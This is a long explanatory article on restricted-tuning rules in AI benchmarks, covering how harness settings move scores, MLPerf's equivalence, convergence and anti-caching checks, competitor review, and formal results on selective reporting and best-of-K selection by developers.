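# Restricted-tuning rules and the gaming of AI capability and safety evaluations

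## What restricted-tuning rules are and how an evaluation can mislead

Developers, buyers and regulators judge artificial intelligence (AI) systems largely by benchmarks. A benchmark pairs a set of test cases with a metric, which is a formula that turns a system's answers into a numerical score. Researchers treat the pair as standing for some task or ability. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) and *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) both take this definition from earlier work. Leaderboards rank systems by their scores, which may be the share of questions a system gets right on a quiz or, on a test of computer hardware, the hours needed to train a model to a given accuracy.

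A system's benchmark score depends partly on how the model is trained, how the questions are worded and how long the model may work on each. Developers who make these choices well get better scores, so some benchmark owners restrict the choices. A restricted-tuning rule is a benchmark rule that fixes settings, lists the few that may change, or caps the effort of searching for good ones. Its usual purpose is to make comparisons between entrants fair. It is harder to say whether it also protects evaluators from false conclusions about what a system can do or how safe it is, because developers can also influence a score in ways that don't involve settings.

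### Settings, and why they move scores

A hyperparameter is a setting that people or a search procedure choose, rather than one the model learns in training. The learning rate, for example, controls how far each training step shifts the model's internal numbers. Nobody can calculate the best value in advance, so developers try several. Each try is a trial, the set of values the procedure may try is the search space, and the number of trials or amount of computing allowed is the tuning budget.

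Giving every entrant the same hyperparameters often favors some entrants over others. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a guide for engineers, gives the example of comparing two models with different numbers of layers. The best learning rate generally depends on a model's design, so a fair comparison has to tune the rate separately for each. An experimenter who uses one fixed rate for both learns which model is better at that rate, and perhaps nothing more. Tuning every setting can also make the comparison unfair, because the more settings there are to tune on a limited budget, the more likely it is that one model gets a good configuration and the other doesn't.

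Once a language model is finished, most of the settings that matter are in the harness, meaning the code, prompts, tools and limits through which a tester runs the model on a test. Even a routine part of the harness can change a score substantially. For example, a model writes its answer in running text, and code has to extract it. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment that applied three extraction rules to the same fixed set of answers and produced scores ranging from 54.59% to 90.37%.

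Testers can score a model on multiple-choice questions by the answer it writes or by the option it rates as most probable. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, compared the two methods. Gemma-4 scored 86.6% by probability and 45.7% by written answer, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% by probability and 85.9% by written answer. The method determines which model scores higher, so no standard correction could put the two sets of scores on one scale. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) similarly concludes that the top model on leaderboards generally can depend on a configuration choice that testers rarely report.

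Memory is another such choice. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation uses to test how well AI systems explore and learn. In September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation ran OpenAI's model through two harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. The other uses the developer's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. At the maximum reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the developer's features. At the low setting, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%. ARC Prize regards both harnesses as legitimate, since one compares models under equal conditions and the other measures what a model can do with the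 features its developer built for it, and it now reports both results with labels.

### Three forms of rule

The standard harness is an example of the first form, fixed settings. Under ARC Prize's testing policy, the developer supplies a model, and the foundation configures and tests it. For each new model, the foundation writes a configuration file that states the reasoning levels and token limits (a token is a word or piece of a word). By default, the model has no web search and cannot run code.

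A second form requires every entry to be equivalent to a reference implementation, which is the benchmark owner's own code. MLPerf, a family of benchmarks for AI hardware and software, uses this form. Its training benchmark measures how long a computer system takes to bring a model to a set quality. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, the closed division requires the same model as the reference, while the open division allows a different model or method. A chipmaker in the closed division can rewrite the code to suit its chips, which is part of what the benchmark compares, but cannot swap in a smaller model that trains faster.

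The third form caps the search for good settings. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes a ruleset of this kind from AlgoPerf, a competition between training algorithms. Each entrant declares one search space for all the training tasks and gets the same number of trials, regardless of computing power. The organisers draw five evenly spread configurations from that space and count the one that reaches the target fastest. They repeat this procedure five times and take the median.

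### Before, during and after the test

A developer can make choices that affect a result at three stages, and each of these rules governs a particular stage. Before the test, the developer chooses the training data and prepares the model. This preparation may include benchmark-specific training, which means training a model on a benchmark's data or on data chosen to resemble its tasks. During the test, the developer chooses the settings. After the test, the developer decides which results to publish and may use best-of-K selection, which means reporting only the highest-scoring of K attempts or variants.

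An invented example shows how much a rule on settings does not restrict. Two firms, Alder and Birch, each build a model that answers 60% of unseen arithmetic questions correctly. A benchmark has 200 arithmetic questions, all worded in the same unusual style. Its rule fixes the prompt, forbids calculators and permits one answer per question. Without the rule, either firm could have gained perhaps four points by having its model answer every question ten times and submitting the most common answer.

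Alder enters its model and scores about 60%. Birch studies the sample questions, writes 5,000 imitations and trains on them, after which its model gets 72% of questions in the benchmark's style and still only 60% of any others. Birch then makes eight versions that differ only in their random starting point, runs each under the fixed settings, and publishes the best result. If every answer is an independent draw, the standard deviation of a single score is

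$$\sqrt{0.72 \times 0.28 / 200} \approx 0.032,$$

or 3.2 percentage points. The best of eight such scores lies on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, which adds about 4.5 points. Birch publishes 76.5% or so against Alder's 60%, and every run obeyed the rule. (Versions of one model tend to miss the same questions, so the last step would usually gain less in practice.)

Actual rules leave the same gaps, sometimes explicitly. ARC Prize's rules for outside submissions set no limit on the computing or money that went into training the underlying models. AlgoPerf's cap covers only the five trials that the organisers run at scoring, after the entrant has chosen the search space. Wohnig and colleagues note that developers can submit to many benchmarks as often as they like and report selectively without breaking any current norm. A rule about settings also doesn't govern which of two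 valid results a developer advertises. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, put the 99.9% from Astra's best run with the developer's memory features in its opening summary. The foundation published both that figure and a lower one on launch day, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out.

Benchmark owners can address the first gap with a different kind of rule, the held-out test, which uses test cases that the owner keeps from the developer until the entry is frozen. Birch's imitations would have worked as well as ever on held-out questions in the same style, but would have earned nothing if the style had changed.

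### Gaming, honest overfitting and noise

Benchmark gaming means deliberately raising a score or rank without a matching gain in what the test's makers want to measure. Birch gamed the benchmark if it wrote the imitations to raise its score. But if its engineers only wanted a better arithmetic model, they might have tested each week's version on the benchmark and kept whatever changes raised the score. After a year, some of those changes would help only with the quirks of these 200 questions. This honest overfitting could inflate the published score just as much as gaming.

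Noise is a third, separate issue. It is the change in a score when someone repeats the same run. To reduce it, MLCommons times each training benchmark several times, drops the fastest and slowest results, and averages the rest. It estimates that the remaining uncertainty is very roughly ±2.5% for image benchmarks and ±5% for others, so a 3% lead on one of its language benchmarks may be only noise. ARC Prize uses a single run.

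Repeated runs reveal noise, and new test cases reveal overfitting, whether or not it was deliberate. ARC Prize checks outside submissions for overfitting by comparing results on public tasks with results on unpublished ones. It accepts a new score only if the two results are within 3 percentage points of each other for ARC-AGI-2, or within 15 for ARC-AGI-3. Distinguishing gaming from honest overfitting requires evidence of intent, such as internal messages, an admission, or a trick with no other conceivable use. An evaluator who only wants an accurate score can ignore the distinction, but it matters to someone writing rules, because a developer who overfits by accident will welcome a better procedure, while one who games the test will look for the next gap in it.

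The line between legitimate tuning and picking a lucky result is blurred in places. An OpenAI contest for training small models in under ten minutes lets entrants tune the training algorithm over many runs, but bars them from trying thousands of random starting points and submitting the luckiest without disclosing it. OpenAI acknowledges in the contest's list of frequently asked questions, *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?*, that there is "no perfectly clean line" between the two. The choice of test can also blur the line. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) took the results of some 55 language models on the eight tasks of the SuperGLUE benchmark and re-ranked the models on every possible set of four tasks. The 70 sets produced six different winners. A researcher who chose four tasks after seeing the results could therefore pick the winner, and the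 published table would look the same as if the tasks had been fixed in advance and the winner left to chance.

### Two directions of error

Most complaints about benchmarks are that scores are too high, and companies have a clear commercial motive to seek high scores. Branford and Kraft say that companies gain publicity, downloads and institutional trust by topping a leaderboard. Wohnig and colleagues cite reports of companies spending hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to do well on ARC-AGI.

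A restricted-tuning rule can also make scores too low. Before Astra, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the poor result to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest records once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that result, but the foundation's own later tests of Astra found a larger gap of the same kind, which supports the explanation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's co-founder François Chollet responded that harnesses built for the benchmark remain off limits, but that general settings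 available to every customer are acceptable if testers report them along with the cost.

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, through prompting, tools, more computing or further training (fine-tuning). Under-elicitation is testing that falls short of the model's real ability because too little of that work was done. On a commercial benchmark, under-elicitation hurts the developer, who will complain, as OpenAI did. On a test for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computers, the developer may have no reason to complain, because a high score can bring restrictions on the product. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*, a Japanese news report, notes that OpenAI placed Astra at the "Critical" level for cyber ability on its own safety scale and would limit requests that could lead to serious attacks. A weaker result would have been more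 convenient for OpenAI, but that incentive does not always decide what a company reports. The launch announcement for Astra also boasted of a 100% score on ExploitBench, a test of cyber ability.

So the same rule can have opposite effects. On a commercial benchmark, a fixed prompt with no tools prevents a seller from inflating the score. In a test for dangerous abilities, it allows a developer to stop looking early, and a low score obtained in full compliance may reassure people who ought to worry. In tests of safety defences, a high score is the reassuring one. If the rules fix the list of attacks, a developer can prepare for that list, and the defence may then fail against an adaptive attack, which is tailored to that defence.

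### What evidence could settle the question

A reader can learn from a rule's text what entrants may not do, but not how often they do it anyway, how strictly the owner enforces the rule, or how many points entrants can gain from what it still allows. Practice can differ from written policy even when nobody is hiding anything. ARC Prize's policy caps the cost of a single run on its semi-private tasks at $10,000. All twelve Astra runs in the table that ARC Prize published cost more than that, from about $17,000 to nearly $50,000. A reader who relied on the policy would have the wrong idea of how the testing was done.

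The most direct evidence would come from an experiment that scores the same systems with and without the rule, then compares both sets of scores with results on a held-out test that nobody could prepare for. If the rule helps, scores obtained under it should predict the held-out results better. For dangerous abilities, the equivalent experiment repeats a test with much more elicitation to see how far the score rises. Formal results can show what a limit on search guarantees and under which assumptions, which no single experiment can do. Because volunteers in an experiment have no product to sell, audits of real entries and records of real cases also matter, though they include only the developers who got caught.

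All of this assumes some agreement on what the score should measure, and often there is none. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which more than half used a contested definition of the ability being tested or did not define it at all. For those benchmarks, even a perfectly enforced rule would not settle what ability a high score reflects.

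## How MLPerf limits tuning and checks for violations

A chip company that enters MLPerf wants to show that its hardware trains or runs AI models faster than a rival's. It can get a faster result by building a faster system or by giving the system less work, for instance by storing the answers in advance. The closed division is meant to reward only the faster system. MLCommons, the industry consortium that runs MLPerf, publishes the rules for this division and the code and logs behind the results.

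*MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng et al., 2019) describes the training benchmark's original design. The benchmark took its metric from DAWNBench, an earlier contest that let entrants change the model and training method freely. This encouraged new methods but made it hard to compare hardware fairly, because a fast result could come from either the machine or the method.

### Equivalence to the reference

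The reference implementation is not designed to be fast. Closed-division entrants may rewrite it in any software framework, but their version must be mathematically equivalent to the original. This requirement covers the model, its starting values, how the data is processed and ordered, and the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the model at each training step.

Equivalent programs can still give different results. Computers round their numbers, so two correct programs that add the same figures in a different order will disagree slightly. Some differences go deeper than rounding. A common optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, keeps a running total $m$ of past gradients and uses it to change the model's weights $w$. (The gradient $g$ measures how the model's error changes with each weight.) The framework Caffe computes

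$$m \leftarrow \alpha m + \eta g, \qquad w \leftarrow w - m,$$

while PyTorch computes

$$m \leftarrow \alpha m + g, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta m.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old total persists. Both versions produce the same weights as long as $\eta$ stays constant, but training schedules usually lower it. PyTorch's version then immediately shrinks the effect of everything in the running total, whereas Caffe's still applies the older gradients at the old, higher rate. According to Mattson and colleagues, the difference is often tiny but can hinder training when the system processes many examples at once. So even when a rule requires the same method, someone still has to decide which differences matter.

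### Time to a quality target

MLPerf measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality. Counting the examples processed per second would be simpler, but it would reward shortcuts that damage the model, such as low-precision arithmetic, whose effects may only appear after tens of passes through the training data. Under MLPerf's measure, a system that processes images quickly but trains the model poorly has to keep training and may never reach the target.

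MLPerf set the targets close to the best known results for each model. In the first round, the image classifier ResNet-50 had to label 74.9% of validation images correctly. A lower target would have taken less compute to reach, but accuracy varies much more between runs early in training, so the timings would have been noisier.

The clock starts when the system first touches the training or validation data. The measured time excludes system start-up, one-off reformatting of the data and, under the 2019 rules, up to 20 minutes of preparing the model, including compiling it for the hardware. Entrants may not move training work into the untimed stage, for example by saving differently cropped copies of every image in advance. A 20-minute allowance would now be much longer than some of the timed results. In the November 2026 round, version 6.1, Google reported training one model to the target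 in 1.70 minutes on 8,192 of its chips.

The number of runs that MLPerf requires to reduce noise depends on the benchmark. In 2019 it was five for vision tasks and ten for all others. Mattson and colleagues chose these numbers by studying the reference implementations, so that 90% of entries from the same system would fall within 5% of each other for vision and 10% for the rest. The requirement has since varied more, and for the closed division of version 3.0, Dell Technologies listed minimums from three runs for a large language model to 40 for medical image segmentation. Because MLPerf drops the fastest and slowest times, only one of the language model's three runs counts.

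### Why some settings have to stay free

A rule that fixed every hyperparameter would favour machines of one size. A training system processes a batch of examples between adjustments to the model, and a large cluster needs a large batch to keep all its chips busy. In the first round, ResNet-50 took about 64 epochs (passes through the training data) to reach the target with batches of about 4,000 images. With batches of about 16,000, it could take more than 80 epochs, which Mattson and colleagues put at 30% more computation. A large cluster can still finish sooner with the larger batch because more chips share the work. Fixing the batch at 4,000 would therefore keep large clusters from running at full speed, while fixing it at 16,000 would make small machines do unnecessary work. The learning rate can't stay fixed either, since engineers commonly raise it in proportion to the batch size.

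MLPerf therefore lists the hyperparameters that entrants may change and restricts their values. In 2019, entrants could change the batch size and learning-rate schedule for every model trained with SGD. They could change no other settings for ResNet-50. For the Transformer translation model, they could also choose between two variants of one optimizer. Settings that aren't on the list must match the reference. Dell Technologies gives the example of weight decay, which discourages large weights. The lists can still be short. AMD, describing its entries for the November 2025 round, names three adjustable settings for one benchmark: the batch size, the learning rate and the number of examples over which the learning rate warms up.

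Mattson and colleagues give two reasons for the restriction. MLPerf is meant to compare systems, not skill at finding hyperparameters, and its designers did not want to penalise entrants who couldn't afford long searches. But the limits they describe apply to the values an entrant may use, not to the number of trials, which AlgoPerf caps. A company with idle chips can therefore test far more of the permitted combinations than a small rival can.

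### Hyperparameter borrowing

MLPerf partly corrects for this inequality during the review after submission, when entrants can read each other's code and logs. An entrant that finds better hyperparameters in a rival's entry may adopt them for that benchmark and resubmit, provided it changes nothing else in its hardware or software. In the sample schedule in MLCommons's submission rules, as of May 2024, entrants must declare any borrowing by the Monday of the third review week, two days before the final code is due.

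Mattson and colleagues report that borrowing improved several entries in the first two rounds, though they don't say how many or by how much. The hardware and software had not changed, so those entrants' first scores were lower only because they had missed settings that the rules allowed. Even with a restricted list of settings, then, some of the gap between entries came from differences in how well entrants searched.

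Borrowed settings worked across different kinds of processor, number formats and software, but companies typically borrowed from systems of similar size. Borrowing is therefore less useful to a company whose rivals run much larger machines. In the November 2026 round, the largest Nvidia system had 10,240 chips and the largest AMD system had 128, according to *MLPerf Training v6.1*, a report by the German technology site Hardwareluxx. Settings tuned for a machine 80 times as large would probably be of little use. Borrowing may also discourage searching, because a company that runs a long search has to show the result to its competitors before publication.

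### Reference Convergence Points

A reviewer can check the listed hyperparameters against a log, but it is harder to check that the code is equivalent to the reference. A mistake or a deliberate change in thousands of lines of code might make the model learn faster than the reference while every listed setting looks correct. MLPerf looks for such changes by comparing how many epochs the entry and the reference need to reach the target. If both do the same computation, the numbers should be about the same, apart from random variation.

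A Reference Convergence Point records how much training the reference needs at particular settings. The benchmark's maintainers must produce these points 12 weeks before entries are due. A program in MLCommons' *MLPerf Logging*, a set of software tools for entrants, then checks each entry's convergence. According to its results page, MLCommons normalises a result to the expected number of epochs when the entry converges in fewer epochs than the reference did with the same hyperparameters.

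Suppose the reference needs 64 epochs at some batch size, and an entry reaches the target in 58 epochs and 10 minutes. If MLCommons scales the time in proportion, the published result is

$$10 \times \frac{64}{58} \approx 11.0 \text{ minutes}.$$

The correction removes the advantage whether it came from cheating, a bug or a lucky set of runs, so nobody has to prove intent. It also removes the advantage from an honest improvement in how the model learns, but such improvements belong in the open division.

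Submitters can still gain an advantage in two ways after the correction. They can choose better values for the permitted hyperparameters, because the comparison uses a reference run with the same values. They can also shorten each epoch without changing how many epochs the model needs. Most changes of this second kind are the engineering that MLPerf is meant to reward, but some are forbidden, such as doing part of the timed work before the clock starts. Only someone who reads the code or logs could catch the forbidden ones.

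### Faster scores on the same hardware

The first two training rounds took place six months apart, on unchanged hardware. Mattson and colleagues found that the best 16-chip results were 1.3 times as fast on average in the second round, even though MLPerf had raised several quality targets, including ResNet-50's from 74.9% to 75.9%. The number of chips used for the fastest overall results also grew by a factor of 5.5, which the paper gives as an average in its text and as a maximum in a caption.

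The paper attributes some of the improvement to better implementations of the benchmarks and some to rule changes. The second round, for example, allowed LARS, an optimizer suited to very large batches of images. The paper doesn't estimate how much each cause contributed. Without that breakdown, readers can't treat the whole gain as evidence of better systems, because allowing a better optimizer can make the same machine look faster. The paper's authors, many of whom worked for companies such as Google, Nvidia and Intel, do believe, however, that much of the gain went into general software and reached ordinary users.

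Software still has a large effect on results. Hardwareluxx reports that in the November 2026 round, AMD gained about 20% on the same hardware and Nvidia between 20% and 85%, depending on the model and application. Coding agents, AI systems that write and test software, now help tune the low-level code. None of this breaks the rules, but a customer who plans to train a different model needs to know whether the gains will carry over.

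Fursin and Altunay (2025) are sceptical, writing in *Framing AI System Benchmarking as a Learning Task* that, in their extensive experience with MLPerf, the heavily optimised results of a few chipmakers can rarely be reproduced on other models, software versions or hardware without extra work. They don't report how many attempts they made or how many failed, and their paper promotes FlexBench, their own extension of MLPerf for testing more models. Mattson and colleagues don't measure transfer either. To settle the disagreement, someone would have to test the winning software on models outside the benchmark and measure how much of the advantage remained.

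MLPerf's availability rules require entries in the "available" category to use software that anyone can obtain and that its makers support for general use. Mattson and colleagues intended this to discourage engineering for the benchmark alone. The rules stop a company from winning with software it never releases, but publicly available software can still contain code that helps only with the benchmark's models.

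The published results have also lacked some information readers need to judge a fast time. According to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.0*, they did not list the precision of each entry's arithmetic until June 2026, when some entrants were already using 4-bit numbers. MLPerf will require this disclosure in future rounds.

### What the inference rules forbid

MLPerf Inference measures how fast a system runs a trained model. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019) describes the first version of the rules. Entrants receive the trained weights, and on almost all benchmarks their accuracy must stay within 1% of the reference model's. ResNet-50 scores 76.46% at full precision, so an entry must score at least 75.70%. MLPerf, not the entrant, supplies LoadGen, the program that sends the queries and records the times.

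The rules permit quantisation, storing a model's numbers with fewer bits to speed up arithmetic. Approved formats in 2019 ranged from 32 bits down to 4, and AMD used a 4-bit format for the language model Llama 2 70B in its 2026 entry. Using fewer bits reduces accuracy somewhat. Entrants may limit the loss by calibrating the conversion on a small data set that MLPerf supplies, but the closed division forbids retraining the model. It also forbids pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it faster.

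One reason for these bans is that some companies employ whole teams to adapt models to their hardware, and an unrestricted contest would favour them. In one test of pruning, AMD removed 21% of the depth of Llama 3.1 405B and reported 82% more throughput with no loss of accuracy. With 33% removed and some fine-tuning, the reported gain was 90%. If the closed division allowed this, a seller might beat a competitor that had a better chip. Customers can prune, however, so closed-division scores can understate how fast the hardware will be in practice. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* says the ban on retraining and pruning may be unrealistic in some cases but puts comparability first.

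MLPerf had to relax the ban almost immediately because small models designed for phones lost too much accuracy at 8 bits without retraining. It retrained these models itself, gave them to everyone and widened their accuracy margin to 2%.

The rules ban caching for a similar reason. A real translation service stores its answers to common queries such as "I love you". But the benchmark's data sets are small enough for a large system to store whole, and its score would then measure memory. Entrants also may not exploit features that exist only in the benchmark, such as the fixed number of queries or the known seed that determines their random order.

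### Tests for caching and other tricks

Much commercial inference software is closed, so reviewers can't always check the code for violations. MLPerf therefore uses validation tests to check how the system behaves. The test for caching sends one set of queries without repeats and another with many. If the system runs significantly faster on the second set, it is probably storing answers. Another test changes the random seed, which would expose a system tuned to the official order of queries. Testers can also replace the whole data set and compare the system's speed and accuracy with its official results.

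LoadGen normally discards a system's answers during a speed run, because logging them would slow the system down. A system could therefore return meaningless answers quickly in the speed run and do the real work only in the separate accuracy run. To prevent this, another test logs a random sample of answers during the speed run and compares them with those from the accuracy run.

Entrants run the required automatic tests themselves, submit the output, and have to explain any problem the tests indicate. Under the May 2024 rules, ResNet-50 needed three tests and most of the other older models needed two. The models closest to the products companies were then selling needed the fewest, with one for Llama 2 70B and none for the text model GPT-J or the image generator Stable Diffusion XL.

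Independent audits go further, because someone other than the entrant repeats the measurement. *MLPerf Mobile Inference Benchmark (2020)* describes a thorough audit for phones. The auditors build the manufacturer's app, install it on a phone restored to its factory state, and measure its speed and accuracy. They accept the result if their figures are within 5% of those submitted. This catches invented numbers and specially prepared phones. The auditors also examine the models and code, because an app that recognised the benchmark and behaved differently would do the same when they repeated the measurement.

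In the first inference round, reviewers found about 40 issues in roughly 180 closed-division results, and MLPerf eventually released 166. Some entries missed accuracy targets or time limits or ran too few queries, and some submitters misinterpreted the rules. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* doesn't say that anyone cheated. Automatic checks found many of the problems, so only about three engineers had to comb through the entries. Some of the issues were surely harmless, but without any review, MLPerf would have published a good number of invalid results.

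### Review by competitors

The other entrants do most of the remaining checking. Under the 2024 rules, each one must review at least one rival's submission. A reviewer who finds a violation files an objection that cites the offending lines of code and the rule. The entrant under review can fix the problem or dispute it. If the review committee upholds the objection and rejects the fix, it may ask the entrant to move to the open division or withdraw.

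Competitors are well suited to checking each other's submissions, since they know the tricks and lose sales when a rival cheats successfully. They also have reasons to be lenient, especially if several of them use the same doubtful technique. Every entrant sits on the committee, which tries to reach what the rules call "grudging consensus" and otherwise votes. Companies may vote on their own cases, which MLCommons defends as a balance of interests because the rivals who accuse them also vote. Outsiders vote only to break a tie, and if none is available, a random number generator decides.

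The committee can also waive small violations. If correcting a problem would change performance by less than 2% in total and would not alter the ranking, the entrant may wait until the next round to fix it. For training results, this tolerance is smaller than the noise MLCommons estimates. After publication, the rules provide for objections when a correction would cut performance by more than 5%. A violation that raised performance by 4% could therefore change a close ranking and remain in the results if it was noticed only after publication.

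The rules also let entrants report selectively. In the sample schedule, the working group's chair circulates everyone's results half an hour after the deadline, and companies then have nearly three weeks to withdraw some or all of their own. A company can thus see that it has lost on one task, withdraw that result and publish the rest. Companies also choose which benchmarks to enter, whereas the older processor benchmark SPEC CPU requires results for every component.

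### Rules for advertising the results

Unusually, MLPerf regulates what companies may say about their scores, using its trademark to do so. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require a company to name the benchmark version and the system it tested, and to label any unreviewed result as unverified. Companies may not compare MLPerf results with results from other benchmarks. When they compare two MLPerf entries, they must point out differences in division, category or number of chips.

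A company that breaks these rules must remove the material within three business days of being told. MLCommons can also demand a public correction or bar the company from future rounds. If the company persists, MLCommons may permanently mark its results as non-compliant.

A November 2026 press release from the cloud company CoreWeave illustrates how the guidelines work. CoreWeave announced that its newest Nvidia system had trained a model 2.7 times as fast as its older one with the same number of chips. In a footnote, it explained that it had derived this ratio from published results and that MLCommons had not verified it. It also advertised the fastest result on another model among systems with exactly 72 chips. Careful readers can see from these details what CoreWeave is comparing, but the company still chooses comparisons that favor it.

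### Violations that leave no record

MLCommons states on its results pages that it sometimes modifies or invalidates published results, and it keeps a public change log. It discloses much less about violations that reviewers catch before publication. The committee's discussions, votes and specific decisions are confidential, although members may describe their general nature when a rule needs changing. MLCommons deletes the private repository that holds the submissions and objections once the next relevant round is public or discontinued. These practices protect companies that made honest mistakes, but they also prevent outsiders from learning how often entrants broke the rules or whether the same ones did so repeatedly.

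The 40 issues from 2019 include only what the reviewers noticed. A round with few objections could mean that the entrants were honest, that the reviewers were lenient or that the tricks had become harder to spot, and the published results would look the same in each case. MLCommons could estimate how many violations reviewers miss by planting entries with known violations and counting how many get through.

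## What formal results say about limiting tuning

Reviewers can reject only the violations they notice, whereas a mathematical result can cover every strategy a developer might use, but only where its assumptions hold. Researchers have proved several results about tuning, selective reporting and training on test tasks, but few of them give a reason to fix the harness settings. The results depend more on how widely a developer may search, how many attempts it may discard, how much it learns from each score, and what it gains by moving up a place in the ranking.

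### Two honest searches with opposite conclusions

A comparison can mislead even when nobody cheats. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, trained one image classifier with several optimizers, including SGD and Adam, which adapts its step size for each weight. When they searched a grid of learning rates and left Adam's other settings at their defaults, SGD did better, as it had in a well-known earlier paper. When they also tuned $\epsilon$, a small constant in Adam's formula, Adam did about as well as SGD. Both searches followed normal practice. Confidence intervals didn't reveal the problem, because they show how much results vary within a search, not what a different search would have found.

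To define the problem exactly, Cooper and colleagues imagine an adversary who wants a reader to believe some claim $p$, such as "SGD beats Adam". The adversary may run any search the rules allow, pick the random seeds and delete unwelcome results, but has an expected computing time of at most $t$. Write $\Diamond_t \mathcal{B}p$ for "the adversary can reliably get the reader to conclude $p$ within time $t$". A procedure is non-deceptive if, for every claim $p$,

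$$\neg\left(\Diamond_t \mathcal{B}p \,\wedge\, \Diamond_t \mathcal{B}\neg p\right).$$

The condition requires that an adversary with that budget cannot produce both the conclusion and its opposite. The two searches over Adam's settings violate this condition. Because the adversary may delete results, the condition covers selective reporting as well as the choice of settings.

One defence is for the reader to accept $p$ only if the results support it and no adversary with budget $t$ could have made them support the opposite. Cooper and colleagues prove in a few lines that this always works, but a reader may have no practical way to check the second half. They therefore give a concrete version for random search, in which a researcher draws settings at random from some distribution. The researcher runs $K \times R$ trials, splits them into $R$ groups of $K$, draws the usual conclusion from each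 group, and keeps only the conclusions on which all the groups agree. This procedure is non-deceptive if

$$R \ge \sqrt{\frac{t\,e^{\gamma K}}{K}}.$$

The constant $\gamma$ limits how much the permitted distributions may differ. No setting may be more than $e^{\gamma}$ times as likely under one of them as under another.

The size of $\gamma$ largely determines whether the defence is practical. Suppose each group has ten trials and the adversary can run 10,000 trials. If the permitted distributions differ by a factor of at most 1.1, the honest researcher needs 51 groups, or 510 trials. If they may differ by a factor of 2, the researcher needs 1,012 groups, or 10,120 trials, which is more than the adversary can run. The researcher can therefore get the guarantee with few trials only when the rules already specify the search closely.

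A benchmark owner could meet the assumption by publishing one search distribution for each algorithm. A cap on trials doesn't meet it. In AlgoPerf, for example, two entrants can declare search spaces that don't overlap. The theorem also doesn't cover the Adam example, because a search that fixes $\epsilon$ and one that varies it can differ without limit. Someone still has to decide beforehand to include $\epsilon$ in the search.

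Consistent conclusions can still be false, as Cooper and colleagues say. If the official range leaves out the values that Adam needs, every group may agree on the same wrong answer. A more cautious rule is also more likely to reach no conclusion. In their test, Cooper and colleagues ran 200 trials per optimizer and used a looser rule than the theorem's. They drew 10,000 subsamples of 11 results, took the majority conclusion from each, and required a set share of the subsamples to agree. About 79% went against the claim that SGD beats Adam, so the procedure rejects the claim with a threshold of 75% but concludes nothing with 80% or 90%. The threshold is therefore one more setting that someone could choose after seeing the results.

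### Publishing the best of K attempts

Selective reporting has a simpler formula when the attempts differ only by luck. Suppose a developer makes $K$ variants of a model, all with the same true score $\mu$, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected value of the highest score is

$$\mu + \sigma m_K, \qquad m_K = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,K\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{K-1}\,dz,$$

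where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. The number $m_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws. It is 0 for one attempt, 0.56 for two, 1.42 for eight, 2.00 for 27 and 2.51 for 100.

Take 27 variants that would each get 70% on an endless supply of questions, and an invented noise level of 1.5 percentage points. The best of them scores about

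$$70 + 1.5 \times 2.00 = 73.0\%$$

on average. A rival whose true score is 72% and who enters once will usually rank lower, despite having the better model. Against a rival of equal ability who enters once, the developer wins 27 times in 28, since each of the 28 scores is equally likely to be the highest.

The number 27 comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes, where one developer tested that many private variants. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified an undisclosed policy there that let a few favoured companies test many variants and release only the best.

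A moderate cap on attempts achieves little because $m_K$ grows slowly. Cutting attempts from 27 to eight leaves 71% of the gain, and only a limit of one removes it entirely. Reducing the noise works better. If the noise comes from the choice of questions, making the test four times as long halves the gain at every $K$. The formula does not include the developer's settings, so fixing them helps only if it makes the scores less noisy.

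Two of the assumptions are doubtful in practice. Variants of one model share many mistakes, and if every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the gain is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. At a correlation of 0.75, the three-point gain in the example falls to one and a half points.

Variants also differ in real ability, so choosing the best one is partly good engineering. If true scores vary across the variants with standard deviation $\tau$, the winner's published score exceeds the average by $m_K\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$, and a share $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ of that excess is real. With $\tau$ and $\sigma$ both at 1.5 points, the published gain is about 4.2 points, and half of it is real. A ban on choosing among variants would lose the real half too. Testing the chosen variant once more, on new questions, keeps the real gain and removes the rest on average.

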